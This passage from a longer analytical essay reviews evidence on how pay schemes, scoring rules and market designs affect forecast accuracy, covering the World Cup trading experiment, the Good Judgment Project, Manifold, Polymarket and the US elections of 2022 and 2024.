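Rank prizes produced the most accurate forecasts on every measure. Luckner had expected performance pay to do best, because every trade affected what the trader earned, and fixed pay to do worst. The performance-pay group's highest-priced contract was correct less often than a random pick from the three contracts would have been.

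Luckner's explanation is that most of the students disliked risk. Before the tournament, 50 students chose between safer and riskier lotteries, and nearly three-quarters took the safer option more often than someone who cared only about average winnings would have. Students on performance pay could lose part of their €50 with every trade, so they were reluctant to pay much for any contract. Everyone also had to trade a minimum amount each week, which probably led some to sell cheaply rather than risk holding a contract that would become worthless. Students competing for rank prizes had little reason to be cautious, since fourth place won nothing.

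The prices fit this account. Exactly one of a match's three contracts pays 100, so their prices should add up to about 100, but in the performance-pay group they added up to only 53. Buying all three at those prices would have guaranteed a profit, but too few people were offering to sell at the same time.

Much of the performance-pay group's poor result comes from this low price level. Scaling up its prices so that the three add up to 100 on average raises the average price of the correct contract from 26.6 to about 50, roughly the same as in the rank-prize group. But scaling doesn't change which contract has the highest price, so the low price level can't explain why that contract was correct only four times in 20.

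The statistical evidence is weak. Differences this large in the average price of the correct contract would arise by chance about 16% of the time. Luckner reports that the gap between nine correctly predicted matches and four was significant, with a p-value of 0.024, but a standard chi-square test on those counts gives about 0.09. Each payment scheme was also tested on only one group of traders, so a few confident but mistaken traders could have affected all 20 of that group's markets. In some ways, then, the experiment provides three observations rather than 60.

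Students on fixed pay made the most trades, although the differences between groups were not significant. They kept trading after meeting the weekly minimum, seemingly because they enjoyed it. But their interest was uneven, and they left four matches without a price, while every market had at least one trade under performance pay.

Luckner warns against applying the result to public real-money markets, because people who choose to bet their own money are probably more willing to take risks than these students were. The experiment is more informative about a company that wants to reward its employees for forecasting, because they wouldn't have taken the job in order to bet.

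### More effort, mostly the same mistakes

Researchers have also studied the effects of pay on tasks other than trading. In a 1999 review that Luckner summarises, Colin Camerer and Robin Hogarth concluded that pay affects average performance in many tasks, particularly those where trying harder helps. Even when pay didn't change the average much, it often made people's answers less scattered. Bonner and colleagues reviewed 131 laboratory experiments in 2000 and found that pay improved performance in about half of them. Paying for each unit of output was the most likely to help, followed by tournaments and then fixed pay. Luckner had expected the same order for the World Cup traders.

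Small payments can also reduce performance. In several experiments by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, people who were paid a little did worse than both people who were paid nothing and people who were paid more. One task was collecting donations for charity, which people may have been happy to do until they were offered a small payment for it.

Forecasters can make mistakes because they don't try hard enough or because they think about the question in the wrong way. More pay should help with the first problem but may do little about the second. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested this with 1,236 students in Nairobi, where they could afford very large stakes. Each student first answered two questions with no bonus. They then answered two questions of a different kind, with a bonus of either 130 or 13,000 Kenyan shillings if they got a randomly chosen one right.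 The larger bonus was more than the median student's monthly income.

The questions test well-known errors of reasoning, including two that can easily affect forecasts. One is neglect of base rates, or ignoring how common something is. Suppose 1% of women screened at age 40 have breast cancer, and the screening test is positive for 80% of women who have it and 9.6% of those who don't. Out of 1,000 women, about 8 with cancer and 95 without it will test positive, so a woman who tests positive has about an 8 in 103 chance, or 7.8%, of having cancer. People usually give a much higher answer. Some students saw the problem in percentages, as here, and others saw it as counts of people with a diagram.

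The other error is anchoring, or being influenced by an irrelevant number. Enke and colleagues generated a number from each student's phone number and year of birth. They then asked whether a quantity, such as the minutes light takes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter, was above or below that number. Students given a high number then gave higher estimates of the quantity.

Students also had to answer two trick questions with tempting wrong answers and work out which cards to turn over to check a rule. The rule was about either numbers and colours or under-age drinking in a bar.

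| Task | Time with standard bonus | Time with large bonus | Correct with no bonus | Correct with standard bonus | Correct with large bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trick questions | 157 seconds | 213 seconds | 34% | 38% | 48% |
| Base rates, in percentages | 303 seconds | 445 seconds | 11% | 11% | 8% |
| Base rates, as counts of people | 369 seconds | 560 seconds | 25% | 25% | 33% |
| Rule about numbers and colours | 175 seconds | 227 seconds | 12% | 19% | 14% |
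| Rule about drinking age | 106 seconds | 135 seconds | 53% | 59% | 62% |

Making the bonus 100 times larger increased the average response time by 39%, so the students were trying harder. But they did significantly better only on the trick questions. Anchoring was as strong with the large bonus as with the standard one. Even with a month's income at stake, students got between about 40% and 90% of answers wrong, depending on the task.

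Response times were almost the same with the standard bonus as with no bonus. That comparison is less reliable, because everyone answered the unpaid questions first, but it suggests that small rewards may not lead people to think much more.

Enke and colleagues had also asked 68 researchers and students familiar with experimental economics to predict the results. On average, they expected the standard bonus to improve performance by about 25% over no bonus, and the large bonus to improve it by another 25%. They may have been wrong partly because students in the experiment who spent another minute on a question were only about one percentage point more likely to get it right.

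These results weaken the case that a large stake makes people reason better, but they don't test the argument that it makes research worth the effort. The students already had the facts they needed for most of the problems and couldn't look anything up. Pay may be much better at getting people to look for information than at correcting base-rate neglect.

### When people can see the payoffs

Forecasters get the best expected score under a proper scoring rule by reporting what they believe, but those who dislike risk may also care how much their payment varies. If someone believes an event has an 80% chance and is paid according to their Brier score, reporting 70% makes their payment depend less on the outcome. They might accept a slightly lower average payment in exchange.

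Economists designed the binarized scoring rule to remove this temptation. Under this rule, a better score raises a forecaster's chance of winning a fixed prize rather than earning them more money. Because the only possible results are winning the prize or not, even someone who dislikes risk should want the highest chance of winning, which they get by reporting their true belief.

*Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022) tested whether people do this. In each of ten rounds, a computer chose a red or a blue urn, and participants reported the chance that it had chosen the red one. The experimenters told them this probability before their first report in each round, so for that report they only had to repeat it.

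A participant who reported a probability q for red had a 1 − (1 − q)² chance of winning $8 if the urn was red and a 1 − q² chance if it was blue. The table gives an example in which the true chance of red is 80%.

| Reported chance of red | Chance of prize if red | Chance of prize if blue | Overall chance of prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
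| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

All the participants read that an honest report would give them the best chance of winning. One group of 60 also saw the chances of winning for any report they considered, and 41.5% of their reports differed from the probability they had just read. Another group of 60 played for the same prize without seeing the chances of winning, and 21.7% of their reports differed. When the true chance was not 50%, the shares of reports that differed were 52.8% and 20.3%.

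Participants who saw the payoffs tended to move their answers towards 50%. Someone who reports a 70% chance of red instead of the correct 80% gives up five percentage points of winning chance if the urn is red, but gains 15 if it is blue. This looks like a good trade to anyone who forgets that red is four times as likely. The mistake lowers the overall chance of winning an $8 prize by only one point, which is worth 8 cents. One participant said they mostly stuck to 50% because it gave a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn came up.

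Danz and colleagues gave another group a calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning. The calculator reduced the rate of false reports only to 39.8% when the true chance wasn't 50%. A further group learned about the payoffs gradually from feedback after each round. Their rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.1% in the last two.

The groups played for the same prize and differed in how much they could see of the rule behind it, so their results don't show that paying people makes them dishonest. Danz and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which people gave better answers when a proper scoring rule determined their pay than when they received nothing for accuracy. But the mathematics of a proper scoring rule doesn't guarantee honest answers. In a later review of such experiments, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund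 and Wilson (2024) conclude that the incentives in the most popular methods of asking for beliefs discourage truthful reports.

But false reports don't necessarily make a crowd's forecast less accurate. When the true chance wasn't 50%, about 47% of reports from people who saw the payoffs were exactly right, 17% were too extreme, and about 36% were too close to 50% or on the wrong side of it. The median of these reports would still be exactly right, though the mean would be too close to 50%. This depends on everybody knowing the same true probability, which real forecasters don't, but it shows why an effect on honesty may not affect the accuracy of the crowd's forecast.

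### Why prizes for rank reward exaggeration

If a contest pays only its top few finishers, forecasters have a reason to give answers closer to 0% or 100% than they believe, because this can improve their chance of a prize.

Suppose a contest has ten independent questions, and a forecaster correctly believes that each event has a 70% chance of happening. The forecaster has hundreds of rivals, some of whom are bound to be lucky, and expects to need an average Brier score of 0.10 or lower to win anything.

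| | Reports 70% every time | Reports 90% every time |
|---|---|---|
| Score if all ten events happen | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Score if nine happen | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Score if eight happen | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Chance of scoring 0.10 or lower | 2.8% | 14.9% |
| Expected score | 0.21 | 0.25 |

An honest forecaster wins a prize only if all ten events happen, while one who exaggerates can still win if one event doesn't. Reporting 90% makes a prize more than five times as likely, even though the expected Brier score is then as bad as answering 50% to everything. The contest rewards an occasional excellent score with no penalty for the usual poor ones. In practice the winning score would also depend on how the events turned out, because the rivals answer the same questions, but the incentive is similar.

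Forecasters can benefit from exaggerating even when they have only one rival. In *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) modelled forecasters who care about both their score under a proper rule and beating someone else. They show that such forecasters should typically report more extreme probabilities than they believe. If two people think an event has a 70% chance and one reports 70%, the other can report 71% and have the better score 70% of the time. Doing so worsens their expected Brier score by only 0.0001. The first person can reason the same way and also report a more extreme probability.

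Lichtendahl and Winkler also show how to adjust these forecasts for the exaggeration. This is harder in a public contest, where the organiser doesn't know how much each participant cares about winning, and some may be there to practise.

Rank prizes can encourage copying as well as extreme answers. A forecaster who leads with one question left can guarantee staying ahead of the runner-up by giving the same answer, whatever either of them believes. Someone far behind needs an unlikely result and should bet on one. The final forecasts in a close contest may therefore reflect the standings as much as what the forecasters believe about the events.

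Rank prizes did best in the World Cup experiment, which seems to conflict with all this. But those students were trading, and when a trader pushes a price too high, others can profit by selling, whereas an exaggerated answer in a poll goes straight into the average. The students were also unusually cautious under performance pay, so the extra boldness that rank prizes encourage may have brought their prices closer to their beliefs. Rank prizes could easily do more harm where forecasters are already confident enough.

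### The price of an honest contest

Paying forecasters according to a proper score rewards honest forecasts, but it makes the organiser's total bill unpredictable. Kilgour and Gerchak (2004), in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, proposed paying each forecaster the difference between their own score and the average score of the others. Forecasters can't affect the others' average by changing their own report, so they still do best by being honest. The payments also add up to zero, so the total bill no longer varies.

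The problem is that forecasters who score below average have to pay. An organiser can prevent this by giving everyone enough money at the start to cover the worst possible loss, but rewards then depend much less on accuracy. With a $1,000 pool and five forecasters, each could start with $200 and gain or lose $200 multiplied by the gap between their average Brier score and that of the others. The gap can't be larger than 1, so nobody can lose more than their initial $200. But a forecaster who beats the others by 0.05, a large margin between good forecasters, ends up with only $210.

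Organisers often prefer one big prize, partly because it attracts attention and partly because it leaves them with a single payment to make. Witkowski, Pennock and three colleagues looked for a way to award one honestly in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*. Their solution is to choose the winner by a lottery in which better forecasts earn a higher chance. For a single question with n forecasters, the chance of winning is

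1/n + (own score − average score of the others)/n

where the score is one minus the squared error. A forecaster can now improve their chance of the prize only by improving their expected score, so exaggeration no longer helps.

The drawback is that luck plays a much larger part. In a contest with 100 people and one question, a forecaster who beats the others' average score by 0.05 has a 1.05% chance of winning, compared with 1% for someone who matches it. For contests with many questions, Witkowski and colleagues suggest awarding one point per question by lottery and giving the prize to whoever has the most points. With enough questions, the best forecaster is almost certain to win, but the number needed can be very large.

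Suppose two people forecast 100 independent events, each with an 80% chance of happening. Dana always reports 80% and Eli always reports 60%. If the prize goes to whoever has the better total score, Dana wins about 99% of the time. Under the lottery, she has a 52% chance of winning each point and wins the contest only about 66% of the time. She would need more than 3,000 questions to get back to 99%. The ordinary contest's large advantage in this example depends on the assumption that both forecasters answer honestly.

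The version with many questions guarantees honesty only if learning the answer to one question wouldn't change a forecaster's beliefs about the others. Real contests often don't meet this condition. Questions about AI progress, for example, may all depend on how quickly the same few companies improve their models.

### Manifold's cheaper currency

In April 2024, Manifold raised the amount of play money users needed to make a $1 charitable donation from 100 units to 1,000. This comes closer than most events to an experiment on a live forecasting site, because the stake changed while the site and many of its users stayed the same.

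The effect on effort was probably small for ordinary trades, because the donations they earned were already tiny. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) describes the formula that sets Manifold's prices. Under this formula, a market whose pool holds 1,000 "yes" and 1,000 "no" shares has a price of 50%. Suppose that 50% is the correct forecast, but a mistaken trader pushes the price up to 55%. Someone who notices can move it back by spending about 95 units on 201 "no" shares, each worth half a unit on average, for an expected profit of 5 units. That profit was worth 5 cents to a charity before the change and half a cent after it. Anyone who corrected such an error was presumably doing it for other reasons, such as their place on Manifold's leaderboards.

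Rasooly and Rozzi measured how well traders correct errors like this one. In 817 Manifold markets, they either placed a bet that moved the price by five percentage points in a random direction or did nothing. Later traders partly reversed the changes, fairly quickly in the first week and more slowly after that, but the effects were still visible 60 days later. Prices recovered better in markets with more traders and in markets where another platform had a forecast of the same event.

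Rasooly and Rozzi then repeated the experiment in a newer type of Manifold market, whose currency users could exchange one to one for US dollars. The results were broadly similar, and traders again corrected only part of the change. If errors had persisted mainly because play-money rewards were small, dollars should have made a clear difference. This evidence is only indirect, because they didn't assign the two currencies to markets at random, and they ran the second experiment to check the first rather than to compare stakes. They also found that Manifold's forecasts were well calibrated when traders' rewards were a mix of donations and reputation.

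The cut mattered much more to people with large balances. A user with 100,000 units could have given $1,000 to charity before it and only $100 afterwards. Anyone who heard about the change in time had a good reason to sell their contracts and donate the proceeds, especially if the contracts had years left to run. Such sales would have moved prices even if the sellers' beliefs about the events hadn't changed. Since large balances have more influence on prices, the change could have affected forecasts even if most users barely noticed it.

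This makes a simple comparison of Manifold's accuracy before and after April 2024 hard to interpret. Prices during the change could have been less accurate because people were cashing out, and later prices could have differed because some users had left or the site had different questions. A more informative test would compare Manifold with another platform on matched questions, in the months before the cut and again once the selling had stopped. If the lower stake made Manifold's forecasts worse, their accuracy should have fallen relative to the other platform's.

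## Geopolitical questions: markets against scored polls

The argument behind the football wager was about whether a market could forecast wars and terrorism. A much larger test on such questions began in 2011, when IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence community, sponsored a four-year forecasting tournament. Several research groups each built a system and ran it on the same questions, with horizons from a few weeks to several months, as *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* explains. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock from the University of Pennsylvania, won. In *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues credit the win to training in avoiding common biases, the use of teams and markets, elite teams for the best forecasters, and careful tuning of the formulas that combined the answers.

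The project also ran an experiment on its volunteers, described in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov, Rescober and colleagues, 2017). More than 2,400 people forecast 261 events over two seasons. The project randomly assigned some of them to a play-money market run as a continuous double auction, in which traders post offers to buy or sell and a trade happens when two offers match. The others answered prediction polls, alone or in teams. The project ranked traders by earnings and poll participants by Brier score. Servan-Schreiber, who had entered his own exchange in the football study, was a co-author.

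In both seasons, market prices were more accurate than the simple mean of the poll answers. But the team polls beat the market when the researchers combined their answers with a more elaborate formula. The polls' lead was largest at the start of long-running questions. One of the researchers later wrote in Scientific American that polls had errors 10 to 20% smaller than markets did.

The winning polls used teams as well as the formula. According to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*, up to 15 people worked together in a team, while the traders worked alone. Strijbis, Bucher and Volpi, in *How accurate are forecasts on geopolitical events from human collectives?*, object that the organisers put a lot of effort into the teams, including arranging meetings, so team members may have been more motivated. That is a fair objection to the general claim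 that polls are better than markets, but it doesn't explain why the polls beat the market when combined with the formula but not when simply averaged.

### From many answers to one probability

A simple mean of everyone's answers includes some that are months old and some from people with poor records, and it tends to be too close to 50%. The project's formula had a step to address each of these problems. Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, used the formula again in the tournament's third season, with settings based on other forecasters' results from an earlier year.

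The first step kept only the most recent 20% of answers. The second gave each person a weight between 0.1 and 1, based on their past Brier scores, and raised it to the fourth power. Someone with a weight of 0.5 therefore had a sixteenth of the influence of someone with a weight of 1, and someone with 0.1 had a ten-thousandth.

The last step, which researchers call extremizing, pushes the weighted average p away from 50%:

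new probability = p² ÷ (p² + (1 − p)²)

| Average before | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability after | 50% | 69% | 84% | 94% | 99% |

The formula squares the odds, so an average of 70% (odds of 7 to 3) becomes 84% (49 to 9). Averages below 50% move towards zero in the same way, so 30% becomes 16%.

Together the steps can change a forecast greatly. Suppose ten people have answered a question, and the eight oldest answers average 40%. The two newest are 80%, from the forecaster with the best record, and 50%, from someone with a weight of 0.5. The simple mean of all ten is 45%. Keeping only the two newest raises it to 65%, weighting them raises it to 78%, and the final push raises it to 93%.

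*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) justifies that last jump, even though neither person's forecast was above 80%. First, random errors pull answers towards the middle. A person who ought to say 98% can be too low by a lot but too high by only two points. Second, each person's forecast leaves out what the others know.

If two forecasters start at 50% and each learns a different fact that doubles the odds of the event, each reports 67%, and so their average is 67%. Someone who knew both facts would double the odds twice and report 80%, which is what the formula gives. If both forecasters had learned the same fact, 67% would already be right and the formula's adjustment would make the forecast worse. If ten forecasters had each learned a different fact of this kind, the right answer would be 99.9% and the adjustment would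 be far too small. The right amount of adjustment therefore depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) bases a statistical model on this idea. The project instead used whatever had worked in the past.

Pushing an average forecast of 70% to 84% improves the expected Brier score only if such events happen more than 77% of the time, the midpoint between the two. It would worsen the score of a crowd that is already well calibrated.

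### Asking the traders what they believed

Dana and colleagues compared a market and a poll using the same 535 people, volunteers whom the project had randomly assigned to its play-money market. Traders had to state the probability of the event before an order could go through, so each order produced both a bid and a poll answer from the same person at the same moment. The 113 questions stayed open for 102 days on average. They included whether China would seize the Second Thomas Shoal, a disputed reef, and whether Kenneth Bae, an American prisoner, would leave North Korea.

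Anyone who traded on at least 25 events received a $250 gift card, regardless of how well they did. The best traders could earn a place on the leaderboard or in the project's elite group.

The scores below use the two-sided Brier score, so someone who always answered 50% would get 0.5.

| Forecast | Brier score | Change from the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Simple mean of stated beliefs | 0.283 | |
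| Most recent 20% only | 0.249 | −0.034 |
| Weighted, mainly by past accuracy | 0.217 | −0.032 |
| Pushed away from 50% | 0.210 | −0.007 |
| Market price | 0.227 | |
| Average of the price and the final belief forecast | 0.210 | |

The same answers could therefore be less accurate than the market or slightly more accurate, depending on how the researchers combined them. Discarding old answers and favouring people with good records accounted for nearly all of the improvement, and the push added little. The final lead of 0.017 over the market isn't statistically significant, because a gap that large would arise by chance about 15% of the time.

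Averaging the price with the beliefs scored 0.210, significantly better than the price alone, which scored 0.227. Some of the improvement was likely arithmetic, since the average of two forecasts never scores worse than the average of their two scores, here about 0.219. But the combined score is well below the market's, and Dana and colleagues reasonably conclude that the traders knew things that their trades hadn't put into the price.

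Nobody paid the traders for stating their beliefs accurately, so the beliefs are also a small test of whether people answer seriously without that incentive. These traders seem to have done so. Only 16% of orders would have lost money if the trader's stated belief was right, and some of those came from people closing a position to lock in a profit. Traders with more accurate beliefs also tended to earn more (correlation 0.55). The traders were highly educated volunteers with no reason to mislead anyone, so the result may not hold for people with something to gain from a false answer.

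A more important limit is that the traders saw the latest price and the outstanding offers before they stated a belief, so their beliefs already reflected some of the market's information. A poll run without a market might have been less accurate.

Market prices scored worse than the combined beliefs in the first half of a question's life (0.271 against 0.232) and slightly better in the second half (0.185 against 0.191). Prices also did worse when the spread between the highest offer to buy and the lowest offer to sell was wide, a sign that few people were trading. By Dana and colleagues' regression, a market with no spread would beat the beliefs in roughly the last three months before a question closed, and a spread of ten points would cut that to about a month and a half.

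The reason for the early gap is still unclear. The gap was mainly in discrimination, which is how well forecasts separate the events that happen from those that don't. Traders may not want to tie up funds for months to earn a few points, but that should mostly damage calibration, by keeping the prices of likely events too low. Dana and colleagues also checked whether offers that nobody had accepted contained useful opinions, but including the beliefs behind those offers didn't help.

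Nobody in either arm risked money, so neither experiment can show how a stake would have affected accuracy. They do show that accuracy can change a good deal while the stake stays the same. The traders' prices would have needed a Brier score only 8% lower to overtake the combined beliefs. It's quite possible that real money would have achieved this by drawing more traders into the slow early months, but it could also have driven volunteers away.

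### Choosing the forecasters

After each season, the project named its most accurate 2% of forecasters "superforecasters" and put them in separate teams. The 2017 comparison excluded them. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) included them, comparing superforecasters with ordinary forecasters in the tournament's last season, both in a market and in team polls.

The elite crowds were more accurate than ordinary crowds three times their size, in both the market and the polls. The difference in accuracy between the market and the polls was much smaller and not statistically significant.

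This market used an automated market maker instead of the double auction that lost in 2017. The market maker is a program that always quotes a price, takes the other side of every trade, and raises the price as people buy. Atanasov and colleagues compared the two designs in a separate randomized experiment with more than 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions. The automated design was more accurate, especially when few people were trading. The auction design, rather than trading itself, therefore probably explains part of the market's defeat in 2017.

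Markets were also good at identifying skilled forecasters. People who joined the elite through their trading profits later did as well in a poll as those who had joined through their poll scores. Among everyone else, rankings by profit were less stable from one season to the next than rankings by Brier score, probably because a single large bet can greatly raise or lower a trader's profit for the year. These results give some support to the idea that play money flows to skilled people, but suggest that a scoring rule can identify them more reliably.

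Access to classified information made less difference than one might expect. The intelligence community ran its own prediction market, in which professional analysts could use classified material. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes a claim that the project beat that market by 25 to 30%. Superforecasters beat the project's own market of volunteers by about the same margin. These results come from geopolitical questions that mostly closed within a year, and don't establish how well superforecasters do on AI.

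### Two tests with money

Strijbis and colleagues ran what they describe as the first real-money market on geopolitical events to have its accuracy evaluated. It covered 55 events in three rounds in 2023 and 2024, with about 300 people trading in each round and an automated market maker setting the price. But the traders, like many in the Iowa film markets, didn't risk their own money. The organisers gave each of them €10 per round and let them keep what they had at the end. The average payout was between €10.88 and €11.90, and the best trader made €198.

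For some of these events, Strijbis and colleagues found a similar question on Metaculus or Good Judgment Open, a public site where anyone can forecast. The market scored much better, with a one-sided Brier score of 0.046 compared with 0.073 for the polls, but the researchers call the comparison imperfect.

The market's lead over the polls depends mostly on one election. The published data refer to 25 events but list 24 forecasts, six of which are about who would become president of Argentina in 2023. The market gave the winner, Javier Milei, a better chance than the polls did, and those six forecasts account for 89% of the total gap. Without them, the market scores 0.018 and the polls 0.022, and the polls were closer on nine forecasts, the market on eight, with one tie. Another entry wrongly records the US debt ceiling as not raised. Correcting it would make both scores worse but leave the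 market ahead. Some pairs of questions also had different deadlines. The fairest reading is that a market with small prizes did about as well as two public polls, and better on one election.

The second test uses Polymarket, a large prediction exchange where traders bet their own money. Its chief executive said on television that it was the most accurate forecasting tool in existence. In response, Karvetski's *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim* compared its prices with superforecasters' predictions for 25 interest-rate meetings of the US, European, British and Japanese central banks. The superforecasters were more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.102 averaged over the meetings, compared with 0.126 for Polymarket. When all 1,756 daily forecasts were weighted equally, the scores were 0.135 and 0.159, and the superforecasters were ahead on 76% of days.

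Karvetski works for Good Judgment, which grew out of the project and now sells superforecasters' predictions, so the company has a clear interest in the result. It also chose a subject on which its panel already had a good record. However, Karvetski used every meeting and day for which both forecasts existed, which left less room to pick favourable cases.

The published comparison covers only 25 meetings and gives no margin of error. The gap totals 0.6 over all of them, and a single surprise could produce almost all of it. Suppose a bank unexpectedly raised rates after the panel had given that a 40% chance all along and the traders 20%, with both putting the remaining probability on no change. If the score adds up the squared errors for the three outcomes, the panel would get 0.72 for that meeting and Polymarket 1.28. The panel's lead on 76% of days suggests a broader advantage, but all the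 days before one meeting share the same outcome, so they are not independent tests.

Even if the gap is real, it can't be attributed to money, because the company selected its forecasters for their past accuracy, while Polymarket was open to anyone who wanted to trade. In the tournament, a selected crowd had already beaten an open one when neither had money at stake. The central-bank result is still evidence against the claim that a large real-money market must beat any poll, because in theory traders could have copied the better forecasts and profited until the gap disappeared.

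### How large a gap to expect

Choosing the right system may matter less than it appears from these contests. In *Prediction Without Markets*, Goel, Reeves and colleagues (2010) asked how much accuracy markets add, using more than 7,000 American football games, nearly 20,000 baseball games and 97 films. Pennock, who had worked on the football study, was a co-author.

For football, Goel and colleagues compared betting markets with two polls and a very simple model. The model starts from the home team's usual 58% chance of winning and adds half the difference between the two teams' recent win rates. If the home team has won 10 of its last 16 games and the visitors 6, it gives the home team a 70.5% chance. One poll was Galebach's contest. For the other, they paid workers on an odd-jobs website three cents per forecast, right or wrong, and averaged the answers of those who said they felt confident.

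The Las Vegas market and TradeSports both had a root mean squared error of 0.46. The model and the two polls each had 0.47, and giving every home team a 58% chance of winning had 0.49. Nevada gamblers bet more than $1.1 billion on football in 2008, but the market was only slightly more accurate than people paid three cents per forecast. Those people's forecasts were noticeably less well calibrated, however, and some of them may have looked up the betting odds, in which case the poll partly reflected the market. In predicting the final difference in points, the model's error was 3% larger than the market's and the contest's was 1% larger. For films, the Hollywood Stock Exchange beat a model based on cinema screens and web searches by 6%.

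Percentages like these look smaller than those from the geopolitical studies partly because the studies measure error differently. Goel and colleagues use the root mean squared error. The Brier score is the square of that, so a small percentage gap in root mean squared error is about twice as large in Brier score. Measured by root mean squared error, Polymarket's error was 11% larger than the superforecasters', rather than 24%, and the market price's error in Dana and colleagues' experiment was 4% larger than that of the combined beliefs.

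Sports leagues try to keep teams evenly matched, which limits how much any forecasting method can gain in accuracy. Goel and colleagues therefore looked separately at games between a team with a winning record and one with a losing record, and the market's advantage was still small. This finding may not carry over to wars and elections, because nobody has thousands of similar past cases to build a model from.

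Average errors also fail to capture how quickly markets react. When Colin Powell scheduled a press conference during the run-up to the 1996 US election, traders on the Iowa market guessed that he was about to withdraw, so the price of his winning the Republican nomination collapsed within minutes.

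## The United States elections of 2022 and 2024

Real-money markets and forecasters with no money at stake disagreed about the United States elections of 2022 and 2024, and each group was more accurate once. In the 2022 congressional elections, the real-money markets did worse than most of the other forecasters. In 2024, they gave Donald Trump a higher chance of becoming president than play-money sites and poll-based models did, and he won.

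### A red wave that never came

One of Manifold's largest traders, the blogger firstsigma, in *What can we learn from scoring different election forecasts?*, compared forecasts from the evening before the 2022 vote. They covered ten questions: which party would control the Senate and the House, who would win six Senate seats, and who would win two governorships. The score for each forecast was

10 × (1 + log₂ p)

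where p is the probability given to what happened. This is the log score on a different scale, with 0 for a forecast of 50% and 10 for being certain and right. The Brier scores below follow from the same ten forecasts.

| Forecaster | Type | Chance of a Republican Senate | Average score (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weighted forecast | Prediction poll | 46% | 3.98 | 0.139 |
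| Metaculus, median | Prediction poll | 60% | 3.72 | 0.147 |
| FiveThirtyEight | Statistical model | 59% | 3.60 | 0.153 |
| Manifold | Play-money market | 58% | 3.09 | 0.166 |
| Polymarket | Real-money market | 66% | 2.52 | 0.187 |
| PredictIt | Real-money market | 71% | 2.12 | 0.204 |
| Manifold, Salem Center tournament | Play-money market | 74% | 1.20 | 0.224 |

In the main comparison, every forecaster without money at stake beat every real-money market. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, later cited the results as showing that this was true without exception, but the Salem Center's tournament, in the last row, is an exception. It ran on Manifold's software with its own play currency, and its prices were the least accurate of all. The two Manifold markets differed mainly in their users, and firstsigma concluded that who uses a market can matter far more than how it works.

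Much of the variation in the table comes from a disagreement about whether polls would underestimate Republicans again, as they had in the previous two elections. Many traders expected that they would. FiveThirtyEight, which forecast elections mainly from polls, stuck more closely to them, partly because past polling errors had not been predictable. The polls turned out to be fairly accurate, and the Democrats kept the Senate. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 10/17/22* (2022) found that, weeks before the election, forecasts of a Republican Senate were already 5 (Manifold) to 17 (PredictIt) percentage points above FiveThirtyEight's.

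Manifold's lead over the real-money markets may have depended on one person. Traders bet most of the play money towards either FiveThirtyEight's forecast or the real-money prices. The trader with by far the largest bet on a Democratic Senate, firstsigma, trusted FiveThirtyEight and moved Manifold's price substantially towards its forecast.

PredictIt's Republican lean in 2022 may date back to the 2016 election. People who bet on Hillary Clinton there lost money and often left, firstsigma suggests, while those who bet on Trump had more money to bet afterwards.

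### What one result can show

Just before the 2024 vote, Polymarket and other real-money markets gave Trump about a 60% chance of winning, while Metaculus, Manifold and the statistician Nate Silver's model gave him about 50%. Many people took his victory as proof that the markets had been right. Peters (2024), in *Prediction markets got Trump's victory right*, contrasted the markets with polls that showed a toss-up. But polls ask people how they will vote, not who will win, and the political scientist Christopher Wlezien told Undark (2026) that comparing polls with markets was "kind of silly". Models such as Silver's are a fairer comparison because they turn polls into a probability.

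In Astral Codex Ten's *Congrats To Polymarket, But I Still Think They Were Mispriced*, Alexander argued that Trump's victory was very weak evidence for either figure. He compared the problem to tossing a coin that is either fair or lands heads 60% of the time. Someone who is 90% sure the coin is fair should still be 88% sure after one head. Someone who starts undecided should still think there is a 29% chance that the coin is fair after five heads in a row.

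Log scores lead to the same conclusion.

| | Score if Trump wins | Score if Trump loses | Average if his true chance is 60% | Average if his true chance is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of 60% | −0.511 | −0.916 | −0.673 | −0.714 |
| Forecast of 50% | −0.693 | −0.693 | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| Advantage of the 60% forecast | +0.182 | −0.223 | +0.020 | −0.020 |

Trump's victory put the 60% forecast ahead by 0.182. Even if 60% was the true probability, the forecast's average advantage over many such elections would be only 0.020, so luck in a single election can easily outweigh the difference in skill. The advantage would reach twice its standard error only after about 390 independent elections, which would take more than 1,500 years at one presidential election every four years.

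The platforms were evenly matched on the sum of their log scores for the main question in each election. The 2024 figures are Alexander's rounded ones, with 50% for both versions of Metaculus.

| | Chance given to a Democratic Senate, 2022 | Chance given to Trump, 2024 | Total log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weighted forecast | 54% | 50% | −1.31 |
| Manifold | 42% | 50% | −1.56 |
| Polymarket | 34% | 60% | −1.59 |
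| Metaculus, median | 40% | 50% | −1.61 |

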